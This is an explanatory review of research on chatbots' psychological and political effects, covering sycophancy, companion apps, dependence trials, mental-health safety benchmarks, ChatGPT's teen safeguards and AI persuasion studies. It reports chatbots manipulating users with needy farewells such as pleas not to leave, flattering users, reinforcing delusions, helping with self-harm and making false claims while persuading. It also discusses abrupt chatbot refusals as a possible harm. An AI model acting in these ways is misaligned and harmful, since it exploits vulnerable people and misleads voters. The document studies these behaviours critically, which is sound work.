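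### Is it wrong to want warmth?

Many people go to a chatbot for sympathy, and good therapists and friends offer plenty of it. A friend might also take someone's side more readily than strangers on Reddit do. The biologist Shaoshuai Meng raised questions about the study's methods in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026). In its reply in *Science*, Cheng's team accepted that the right comparison depends on whether people expect a chatbot to act as an adviser, an assistant or a neutral outsider. The team had compared chatbots with people who had no stake in the quarrel, and it calls the comparison with close friends an open question.

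Blunt responses also have risks. Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective. Morrin and colleagues warn against chatbots abruptly refusing to continue, comparing this to a therapist walking out when the conversation gets difficult. They cite research linking premature endings in psychotherapy with worse outcomes, but acknowledge that this doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule harmful.

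But a chatbot can be warm without agreeing. In Cheng's first experiment, how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends depended on whether the reply took their side, while a warm tone made no significant difference. Clinicians make a similar distinction when they validate a patient's feelings without confirming the patient's beliefs. A chatbot could have told the London patient that his ideas must feel thrilling, that five hours of sleep in six nights was dangerous, and that he should talk to his doctors before refusing the medication.

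Warmth may be harder to separate from agreement in training than in a single reply. A 2025 study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training models to be warmer also made them more sycophantic and less reliable. This may be a particular problem for companion apps, whose makers sell affection.

Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward only when a reply agrees with something false, so that kindness itself would not be penalized. They have calculated how large the penalty should be but have not tested that version in training. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement, including soft agreement that looks like neutrality, and examples in which the developer knows that the user is wrong. Such examples are easy to collect for quiz questions but much harder to collect for cases like a man writing that his mother is poisoning him, because the chatbot has only his word for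 it.

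## Do chatbots manipulate users' emotions and make them dependent?

When a user says goodbye, some companion apps reply with a plea such as "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" This is a fairly clear case of manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. If an app truthfully warns a user that an unsaved story will disappear, it gives them a reason to stay that they can weigh. The plea gives no such reason, because the program doesn't need anybody, so it works only if the user feels guilty anyway.

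Manipulation in this sense doesn't require the model to intend it. Some orchids look like female wasps and are pollinated by males that try to mate with them, though no orchid intends to deceive. A chatbot's needy goodbye could develop similarly if replies like it scored well in training, or the company might have asked for it. Five of the papers that Diel and colleagues reviewed warn of manipulation or deception, which the review attributes to intentional programming or unintentional training.

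Some features that keep people coming back are clearly deliberate. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection* describes apps that unlock new capacities for frequent users, and bots programmed to seem dependent on daily visits. According to Scientific American, some apps wait a random time before responding, because unpredictable rewards tend to keep people hooked. Many companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so their makers profit when people stay longer. It is harder to tell where needy language comes from, but the training on human approval that encourages sycophancy might encourage neediness too.

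### Saying goodbye to a companion app

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond when someone tries to leave. It first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations included a farewell, and the share could exceed half in the longest ones.

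GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with the app, then the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of them sorted the replies by hand. They found manipulation in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai. They found none in replies from the sixth app, Flourish. The paper's headline average of 37.4% excludes Flourish. The average for all six apps is 31%.

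The team then ran an experiment with 1,161 adults, who chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion built on GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. After that, they could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Average time stayed | Messages sent |
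|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Wishes the user a peaceful day | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Fear of missing out | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Restraint | Pretends to grab the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
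| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as before | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

(The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.)

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral reply did. The most effective one produced about 16 times as many messages, mainly because people who got a neutral reply sent almost none. The actual increase was three or four messages and less than a minute and a half. Some of the extra messages were from people repeating that they were leaving. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which participants wrote back, and 75.4% included such a message. Many of these participants were polite, and one told the chatbot, "You have been more than enough".

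Curiosity explained much of why the "one more thing" tactic kept participants talking, while the other tactics made them angry enough to reply. Participants didn't seem to stay because they were enjoying themselves. But the software told them when to say goodbye, so none of them had chosen to leave. Outside the experiment, the tactics might work less well on people who need to be somewhere, and better on those who have talked to the same companion every night for a year.

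In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15, so it doesn't depend on an established bond. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The score was 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply, 70 after the plea not to leave, and 74 when the app described grabbing the user's arm. It was 43 after the promise of one more thing, although people rated that reply as more manipulative than the neutral one. The risk of losing customers may therefore lead companies to drop the crudest tactics, but probably not the promise of one more thing, which held people longest.

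The test of the apps has two main weaknesses. First, a program played the user, so the percentages show what the apps write, not how often real people see it. Second, the researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and some of these were presumably meant to be possessive. Users who chose such a character might be disappointed by a cheerful goodbye. That excuse is weaker for Replika, which presents itself as a caring companion.

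Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose), has a clean record, which shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. The paper doesn't establish why the other apps behave differently, but De Freitas and colleagues list the developers' instructions, optimisation of the model and side effects of fine-tuning as possible causes. They include no response from the companies.

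### Four weeks with a chatbot

Emotional reliance means attachment to a chatbot at the expense of human relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Keeping someone in a conversation for an extra minute falls far short of that, and researchers can only detect reliance by following people over time.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 981-person trial that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI. The researchers asked each participant to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to one of nine conditions, each combining text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Personal topics included what the participant was grateful for, and impersonal topics included how history had shaped technology.

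The conditions made very little difference. Compared with text, the engaging voice lowered loneliness by 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4 and emotional dependence by 0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5. Compared with a free choice of topic, personal topics raised loneliness by 0.03 and lowered dependence by 0.06. Even these small effects are uncertain, because the researchers adjusted for the time people spent chatting. The engaging voice increased that time from 4.35 minutes a day with text to 6.16, and adjusting for something the treatment changed can undo part of the benefit of random assignment.

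Across all nine conditions, people were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but also socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes, since the trial had no group without a chatbot.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger British trial that varied the chatbot's character more precisely. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. Adding the vector made Meta's Llama-3.1-70B "relationship-seeking", meaning it joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model formal and distant. The team made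 five versions, from very cold to very warm.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The conversations were about either personal and emotional matters or British politics, and the researchers also varied whether the model remembered earlier chats. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones.

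| Outcome | Difference, warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chats were, first session | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging the chats were, twentieth session | +4 points |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health (depression, anxiety, wellbeing) | 0.00 standard deviations |
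| Social health (loneliness, social ties) | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant |

The warm models made people more attached without making them feel better or worse over the month. Any effect on emotional health was probably small, since the trial was large enough that the margin of error was only about 0.05 standard deviations either way. But this result only compares one chatbot with another. People who discussed their feelings ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, but did about as well as people who had talked to the model only once. A month of emotional conversations therefore seems to have neither helped nor harmed them.

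Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern known from addiction. They found it in 23% of participants. For every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. When the warm model also discussed emotional matters, there was one more for every 11 people. The pattern is not a diagnosis of addiction, and "wanting" meant feeling sad when conversations ended. People were counted based on whether a few ratings rose or fell, so the 23% may include some whose feelings hardly changed.

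People found warm models more engaging, but this advantage shrank over time, which helps explain how clinginess could arise without anyone planning it. Developers usually collect ratings of single exchanges, where a warm model's advantage is greatest. If they train on those ratings, they will overestimate how much people will like the warmth a month later. Attachment peaked with moderately warm models and was lower with the warmest. By the team's measure, the typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway from neutral to that peak.

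A smaller trial did include people who used no chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) assigned 183 people to either chat daily with a companion or play word games for 21 days. It found that the companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships, though a trial of this size could easily miss a small effect. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, which is a reason for caution about calling companions "addictive".

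### Why do heavy users fare worse?

In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, whatever version they had. But they had chosen how much to use it, so they may have been worse off already.

This kind of selection can produce a strong association on its own. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are very lonely, and 40% of them use a chatbot heavily, compared with 10% of the other 800. Half of the 160 heavy users would then be very lonely, compared with one in seven of the light users, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which removes much of this problem but not all. For example, someone who went through a breakup in the second week would probably talk to ChatGPT more and also feel lonelier in the fourth week.

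Some direct evidence suggests that distress comes before chatbot use. Diel and colleagues cite a study of Danish high school students in which loneliness and low mood prompted students to turn to chatbots for social support. But the influence may run both ways. A meta-analysis of 21 papers, also in their review, found links in both directions, and *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower wellbeing through less contact with people. For example, a lonely student might start chatting for company, then turn down an invitation because chatting is easier.

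The trials can't rule this out, because they tested only light use. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. They also received $100 for finishing, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's companion paper. By contrast, *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care*, a study of Reddit posts, describes a user who reported spending more than 12 hours a day with AI and paying less attention to sleep, meals and family.

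Researchers also disagree about what counts as dependence. One study in the review by Diel and colleagues classed 76% of 1,000 chatbot users as lightly to moderately dependent. Many questionnaires in this field are adapted from scales for smartphone or internet addiction, and some may not distinguish needing a chatbot emotionally from relying on it for work. According to a review of 12 studies in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026), people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but the studies don't establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

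Some users describe something much like addiction. Neuroscience News reports on an analysis of 334 Reddit posts by people who said they were addicted to chatbots or feared they were. Some couldn't stop thinking about the chatbot, felt anxious when they tried to quit, or said that their work, studies or relationships had suffered. Such posts can't show how common these experiences are.

### Missing a model

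People sometimes discover how attached they are to a chatbot when the company changes it. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then temporarily restored it for paying customers after users protested. In the study of Reddit posts about health, one user who regarded ChatGPT as a close friend reported that their conversations were going to GPT-5 instead and wrote, "She is not there anymore," probably referring to GPT-4o.

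Users of other chatbots besides ChatGPT have also felt this kind of loss. Diel and colleagues describe interviews with 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. Users compared the loss to a death, and some tried to recreate their companion on another service. De Freitas and colleagues report that Replika users reacted with something like grief when the company removed erotic role-play.

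Such reactions show that some people care about a particular model or character, not just about having a chatbot that works. Someone who calls GPT-4o "she" probably misses more than a familiar tool, though a few users may have missed only that. But grief shows attachment, not harm, just as grieving for a pet doesn't mean the pet was bad for its owner. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* notes that accounts of loss neither estimate how common such bonds are nor show that the chatbot caused the harm people report. OpenAI's unverified estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened attachment comes closer to measuring how common these bonds are.

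To test attachment through behaviour, Kirk and colleagues gave participants the option of spending extra time saying goodbye to the model at the end of the study, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single one, although the team had not randomly assigned people to these two groups. Some people were probably just being polite, since many also said goodbye to the coldest version of the model.

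Users' attachment to a model makes it harder for companies to decide what to do when the model turns out to be unsafe. Withdrawing a model as prone to flattery as GPT-4o may protect some users and distress others, and it may well do both to the most attached users.

### Can a chatbot relieve loneliness?

Companion chatbots can probably reduce loneliness in the short term. In one study from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by the farewell study's three researchers and Stefano Puntoni, people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Their average loneliness score fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it, a bigger drop than they had expected. The effect was small by the usual standards and generally shrank over the week. Loneliness also declined over the week in the comparison group, so the fall from day to day is weaker evidence that the chatbot helped than the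 fall within each session.

Small, brief relief can still be worth having, especially when nobody else is awake, and the people who need it most may benefit most. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which AI companion use was associated with higher wellbeing, most strongly among the very lonely. The association doesn't show that companion use improved their wellbeing, and the results for heavy users point the opposite way. Both findings could be right if moderate use helps lonely people and heavy use replaces the company they still have.

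*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on therapy and companion chatbots, treats short-term symptom relief from structured therapy chatbots as better established than the benefits of companion apps. The evidence for therapy chatbots doesn't show that companion apps are good for people, because a therapy programme has a purpose and an end, which a companion app lacks. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, reports research suggesting that companions can improve a user's own mental health while harming their relationships with other people.

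In *Tool or Companion* (*JMIR Mental Health*, 2026), Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira accept that chatbots can relieve loneliness briefly and could help with journaling, tracking symptoms or getting through a wait for treatment. But they object to treating a chatbot as a companion, because it responds to what the user confides but has nothing of its own to risk and can't be held to account. They argue that developers should present chatbots as tools that support human care and relationships.

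The paper also acknowledges that limits have a downside. It quotes a user who had shown strong emotion to an AI and was refused: "it seems like you lost your last chance to talk to people." To someone in that state, a chatbot that presents itself only as a tool may feel like one more rejection. On the other hand, the research it reviews finds that people often rate AI replies as more empathic than human ones but generally prefer to receive empathy from a person when given the choice.

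Design can change how people see a chatbot. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm versions moved people's view of the model 14.5 points along a 100-point scale from tool to friend, mostly within the first week. It is less clear that seeing a chatbot as a tool prevents dependence. Fang and colleagues found that among people who used ChatGPT for longer each day, emotional dependence rose more steeply in those assigned impersonal topics than in those free to choose their subject. In Kirk's survey of British adults, a third had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, and most of those had used a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, which people mainly use as a tool.

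## How are chatbots tested for these failures, and do the safeguards work?

In tests, recent chatbots almost never encourage suicide, and they go along with delusions much less often than GPT-4o did. They do worse when a user only hints at danger, when the conversation is long, or when the request looks like an ordinary writing task. Outsiders have done less testing of ChatGPT's alerts and age checks, and the results so far are poor.

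### Building a benchmark

Researchers can't ethically wait for real users to get into danger, so they usually test chatbots with invented users. In *K-Bench*, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 profiles of imaginary patients. Most involve suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, and some involve no risk. The profiles include the patient's history, who might help them and how readily they reveal what is wrong. GPT-4o plays the patient for up to 20 turns, so a danger can emerge gradually.

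The team then grades each conversation on a list of questions, such as whether the chatbot recognised the risk and whether it asked about it. Six clinicians graded 151 conversations, with at least three grading each one, and the team settled their disagreements to produce a consensus. But K-Bench has 25,000 conversations across 125 combinations of model and settings, too many for six people to grade, so GPT-4o does most of the grading too.

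This automated judge matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while two clinicians agreed with each other on 89.4%. The comparison favours the judge, because a consensus reduces the effect of individual clinicians' errors. Clinicians disagreed most about the severity of suicide risk, where two clinicians gave the same rating only 65.7% of the time. This disagreement limits how reliably any benchmark can establish the right answer.

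The team also checked whether its simulated patients talk like real people by comparing them with users in 50 real conversations with an AI system. The two groups were fairly similar, but the studies that supplied the real conversations had excluded anyone at risk, so the check can't show whether the simulated suicidal patients are realistic.

### What the suicide tests have found

Early tests mostly used single questions. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2025 study in which McBain and colleagues asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide. Experts had sorted the questions into five levels of risk. Because models can answer the same question differently each time, the researchers asked each chatbot every question 100 times, for a total of 9,000 responses.

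ChatGPT and Claude always gave direct answers to the lowest-risk questions about suicide, and all three chatbots declined to answer the highest-risk ones. For questions between those extremes, the level of risk made no significant difference to how often the chatbots answered directly. The odds of a direct answer were twice as high for Claude as for ChatGPT, and about a tenth as high for Google's Gemini as for ChatGPT. But a direct answer can be good or bad, and refusing to say how common suicide is doesn't protect anyone. All three models are now several generations old.

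Newer tests use whole conversations. Spring Health, a mental health company, launched VERA-MH, an open benchmark that tests how chatbots detect and respond to suicide risk. According to Vowels and colleagues, it consists of 90 simulated conversations of 20 turns each, and its published results cover models from only three companies.

Mpathic, a company in Seattle, had clinicians design 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each and used them to test six models in May 2026. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest combined score for safety and helpfulness, while GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful replies. All six did worse on eating disorders, which people often present as dieting or fitness. AI companies pay Mpathic to help improve their models, so it has a commercial interest in finding problems and selling fixes.

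The best models score close to the maximum on K-Bench, published in September 2026. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, at 98.96 out of 100, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest on the combined measure of handling risk, at 96.11. The average for clinical judgement was 99.8, but the average for exploring a risk was 79.9, and the weakest entry scored 22.1. A chatbot that offers sympathy without asking questions won't find out whether someone who writes "I can't do this anymore" is talking about their job or about ending their life.

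*HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which compares 20 models on 610 conversations related to mental health, found that the top models were statistically tied, so small differences among them probably mean little.

DistressBench, a test by the company Scale AI, gave a much worse result in October 2026. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognised that the user was in distress but failed to refer them to help in about 35% of conversations. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes apparently the same research in similar terms. This result is hard to reconcile with near-perfect clinical judgement on K-Bench. The two tests may use different scenarios or different rules about when a referral is necessary, and clinicians could reasonably disagree about those rules.

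### What the delusion tests have found

In August 2026, Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the largest independent test so far. It ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 versions of models released since May 2024. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newer models almost never endorsed suicide or helped with it.

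Many of the remaining failures occurred when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Some models still helped with a farewell letter, or with a story whose details suggested it was about the user's own suicide. Transluce could test the older models only through the interface for software developers, because their makers had withdrawn them from the consumer apps. The versions most people used in those apps may have behaved differently.

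*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses real conversations instead of simulated ones. Its 589 extracts come from the chat logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Moore had studied these logs before. The researchers give a model the conversation up to one of the user's messages, and the model writes the next reply. An automated judge checks the reply for 16 kinds of behaviour. The researchers then discard the reply and return to the original conversation for the next test, so they measure single replies and not how a longer conversation with the new model would have affected the user.

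| Type of behaviour | Original replies | GPT-4o, tested again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional, such as endorsing a false belief | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Relational, such as expressing romantic feelings | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Helping with harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

GPT-5.4 did much better than GPT-4o, but the improvement hasn't been steady. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed more delusional behaviour than the older GPT-4 Turbo. Other companies' models also varied widely. Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's xAI, showed relational behaviour in 53.4% of replies and helped with harm in 11.6%. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, was the least sycophantic of all but discouraged harm in only 5.0% of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4, a difference that a single safety score would hide.

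Longer chat histories made several behaviours worse. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, rising to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages.

The exact percentages are less certain than they look. GPT-5.1 did the grading, but the scoring thresholds came from the team's earlier study, in which a different model did the grading and agreed only moderately with human raters.

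### OpenAI's own results

More than 170 mental health experts helped OpenAI with its October 2025 update to GPT-5, according to the company's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In the post where it estimated how many of its users were suicidal, OpenAI reported that the share of replies that complied with its guidelines rose from 77% to 91% on a set of hard conversations about suicide and self-harm. Failures therefore fell by about three fifths.

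OpenAI wrote the guidelines, trained the model to follow them and chose the test conversations, so outsiders have to trust the company on much of this. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so whether some replies pass depends on which clinician rates them.

MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is easier for others to check because it is open. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) argues that earlier tests focused on emergencies and left out situations such as everyday stress or supporting a friend. DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 1,215 invented conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted criteria for grading replies. More than 80 licensed experts helped develop it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on two newer models, includes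 the benchmark alongside tests in which simulated users try to provoke bad replies.

Any developer can train a model on a published test and raise the model's score without making it safer in other conversations. Vowels and colleagues keep K-Bench's test materials secret for this reason, so outsiders can't fully check K-Bench.

### What a score can't show

Benchmarks contain hard cases because easy ones wouldn't separate good models from bad, so failure rates on benchmarks don't predict failure rates in ordinary use. Suppose that a model fails in 9% of a benchmark's conversations about suicide, but in only 0.5% of easier ones. If one in 20 real conversations about suicide is as hard as the benchmark's, the model will fail in about 0.9% of them. If half are that hard, it will fail in nearly 5%. Only data on real use can show which rate is closer to the truth. Even the lower rate would mean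 about 11,000 failures a week if each of the 1.2 million users in OpenAI's estimate had one such conversation a week.

DelusionEval shows how much the choice of cases affects the results. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies whose source is known, yet it behaved far better when the researchers reran it on the same conversations. They had picked those conversations because the original replies were bad, and some of those replies were presumably worse than usual for GPT-4o. A new model would look better than the original replies even if it were no better than GPT-4o, so comparing GPT-5.4 with the second run is fairer.

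A benchmark's overall score also depends on what it counts. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, found that ten models avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1% of evaluations. The 809 measures cover more than how chatbots respond to people in crisis. They include, for example, whether a chatbot supports the user's own learning, which was a common weakness, while emotional support was a common strength.

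A better score also doesn't guarantee fewer injuries. A user who gets a good reply may ignore it, ask another chatbot, or call a crisis line and find it busy. A model that discourages suicide more often will probably prevent some deaths, but none of these benchmarks measures what happens after the conversation ends, and most of their users are fictional.

### Safeguards around the model

OpenAI has added several safeguards to ChatGPT that don't depend only on the wording of a reply.

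| Safeguard | What triggers it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis line, in a reply or a banner | Signs of distress in the conversation | The user getting in touch |
| Teen mode | A stated age of 13 to 17, or a program's estimate | Honest registration or a correct estimate |
| Parental alert | "Limited high-risk situations" | A parent having linked accounts with the teenager |
| Trusted Contact | Signs that the user is in distress | The user having named someone beforehand |
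| Human review | Disturbing messages | Enough staff to read them in time |

The program estimates a person's age from how old the account is, when and how they use it, what they talk about and what age they have given. OpenAI launched its teen mode, ChatGPT for Teens, in August 2026 and added parental alerts related to eating disorders.

In October 2026 the advocacy group Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT's teen mode an "unacceptable risk". Its researchers had sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought necessary. It did reliably refuse explicit sexual role-play.

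The parental alerts did worst. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes a tester posing as a 13-year-old who spent 15 minutes talking about harming herself on an account linked to a parent, without triggering an alert. On another account, a tester wrote that she needed to make a plan to end her life, and again no alert was sent. None of more than a dozen new accounts produced an alert, even after an hour. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts.

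The only alerts came from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so the institute suspects that alerts depend more on an account's history than on what a teenager has just written. That could be reasonable, because a new account that immediately brings up suicide may look like a prank or a test. Real teenagers usually have a longer history, so the alerts may work better for them than for the testers. But a system that relies on a pattern will miss a teenager who mentions a plan for the first time, when a parent who has linked the accounts would probably expect a warning.

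Age estimation also failed. Testers who had registered as adults stayed in the adult version of ChatGPT for days, even after they wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. A child who lies about their age when signing up may therefore get neither the teen mode nor the alerts.

The institute also says that some protections got worse after the launch. It sent the same prompts from the same kinds of accounts both times, but OpenAI may have changed other things in those weeks. The institute takes money from technology companies, including some whose products it rates, and says they have no influence over its results. Its director, Tom Siegel, told NPR in *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that teenagers shouldn't use it for now.

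Adults have to set up Trusted Contact themselves. This may be difficult for someone in a crisis, according to *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, 2026). People who plan ahead while they are well are the most likely to manage it.

Human reviewers might catch what the software misses, but the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the millions of messages it has to search. One former reviewer said the work felt like reading people's diaries.

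### The cost of more alerts

More sensitive alerts would cause more false alarms, and better software would help only up to a point. Trained clinicians often disagree about how severe a suicide risk is, and Elbarbary and colleagues cite research in which traditional risk factors predicted suicidal behaviour only slightly better than chance. Alerts are hardest to get right in the unclear, intermediate-risk cases, where the chatbots in McBain's study also failed to tell one level of risk from another.

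False alarms can do harm. An alert could tell an abusive parent what their child has been saying, and parents who get several mistaken warnings may start to ignore later ones. Having a person check each case first will reduce mistakes, but it means a stranger reads a teenager's private messages, and it delays a warning that may be urgent.

Teenagers who expect a report may confide less and may also open a second account posing as an adult, which the October tests suggest is easy. No one knows how many would do this. Researchers could find out by comparing what teenagers write before and after a parent links the accounts, though families who link accounts may differ from those who don't. OpenAI could tell teenagers exactly what triggers an alert. That would be fairer, but it would also show teenagers who don't want help what to leave out.

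## Can a chatbot change political views and votes?

Researchers have far more experimental evidence on whether chatbots change political views than on whether they contribute to suicide or delusions. In trials, about ten minutes with a chatbot can shift opinions by several points on a 100-point scale, and sometimes by more than ten points. The shift is much smaller when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and politics comes up only in passing.

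Political persuasion by a chatbot becomes a problem if the chatbot misinforms people, hides that it is arguing for a side, or gives whoever controls it an influence over elections that voters don't know about. Changing someone's mind isn't harmful in itself, and an argument that gives people reasons they can weigh is not manipulation.

### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, participants read a statement about a policy and rate how much they agree with it from 0 to 100. They then chat with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rate the statement again. A control group talks to a chatbot about something neutral. If the first group ends at 58 on average and the control group at 49, the persuasive effect is 9 points. Some teams contact participants again weeks or months later to see how much of the effect remains.

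The same small rise in average support can change different numbers of votes. Suppose a chatbot raises average support for a ballot proposal by 3 points on a 100-point scale in a group of 100 people, who vote yes if their support is above 50. If everyone moves by 3 points, only people who started just below 50 will change their votes. That might be three people if opinions are spread evenly, or nobody if the group consists of firm supporters and firm opponents. If 94 people don't move and six go from 25 to 75, the average also rises by 3 points, but six votes change.

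The experiment also leaves out everyone who never has such a conversation. If 2% of voters have one and 3% of those switch sides, 0.06% of all votes change. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 0.12 percentage points. If 60% of the effect fades before election day, the margin moves by about 0.05 points, which would matter only in an extremely close vote.

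### Two studies from December 2025

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the larger of two studies published that month. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Talking to GPT-4o shifted opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written.

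The researchers varied the models and their instructions to find out what makes a chatbot persuasive.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | +3.5 |
| A second program picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | +2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | +2.3 |
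| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 |
| Information about the user | +0.4 |

Tailoring arguments to each voter made the least difference, although many people have worried that AI will do this. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The model's size mattered more, and how developers trained it after its initial training mattered more still. Picking the best of several replies made a small open model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so an organisation wouldn't need a leading company's best model to persuade people.

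The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them produce more checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the differences in persuasion between the experimental conditions.

The extra claims were less accurate. Across the whole study, 81% of claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence. A model that has to produce 25 claims in one conversation may run out of accurate ones. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both studies, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway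 voters*.

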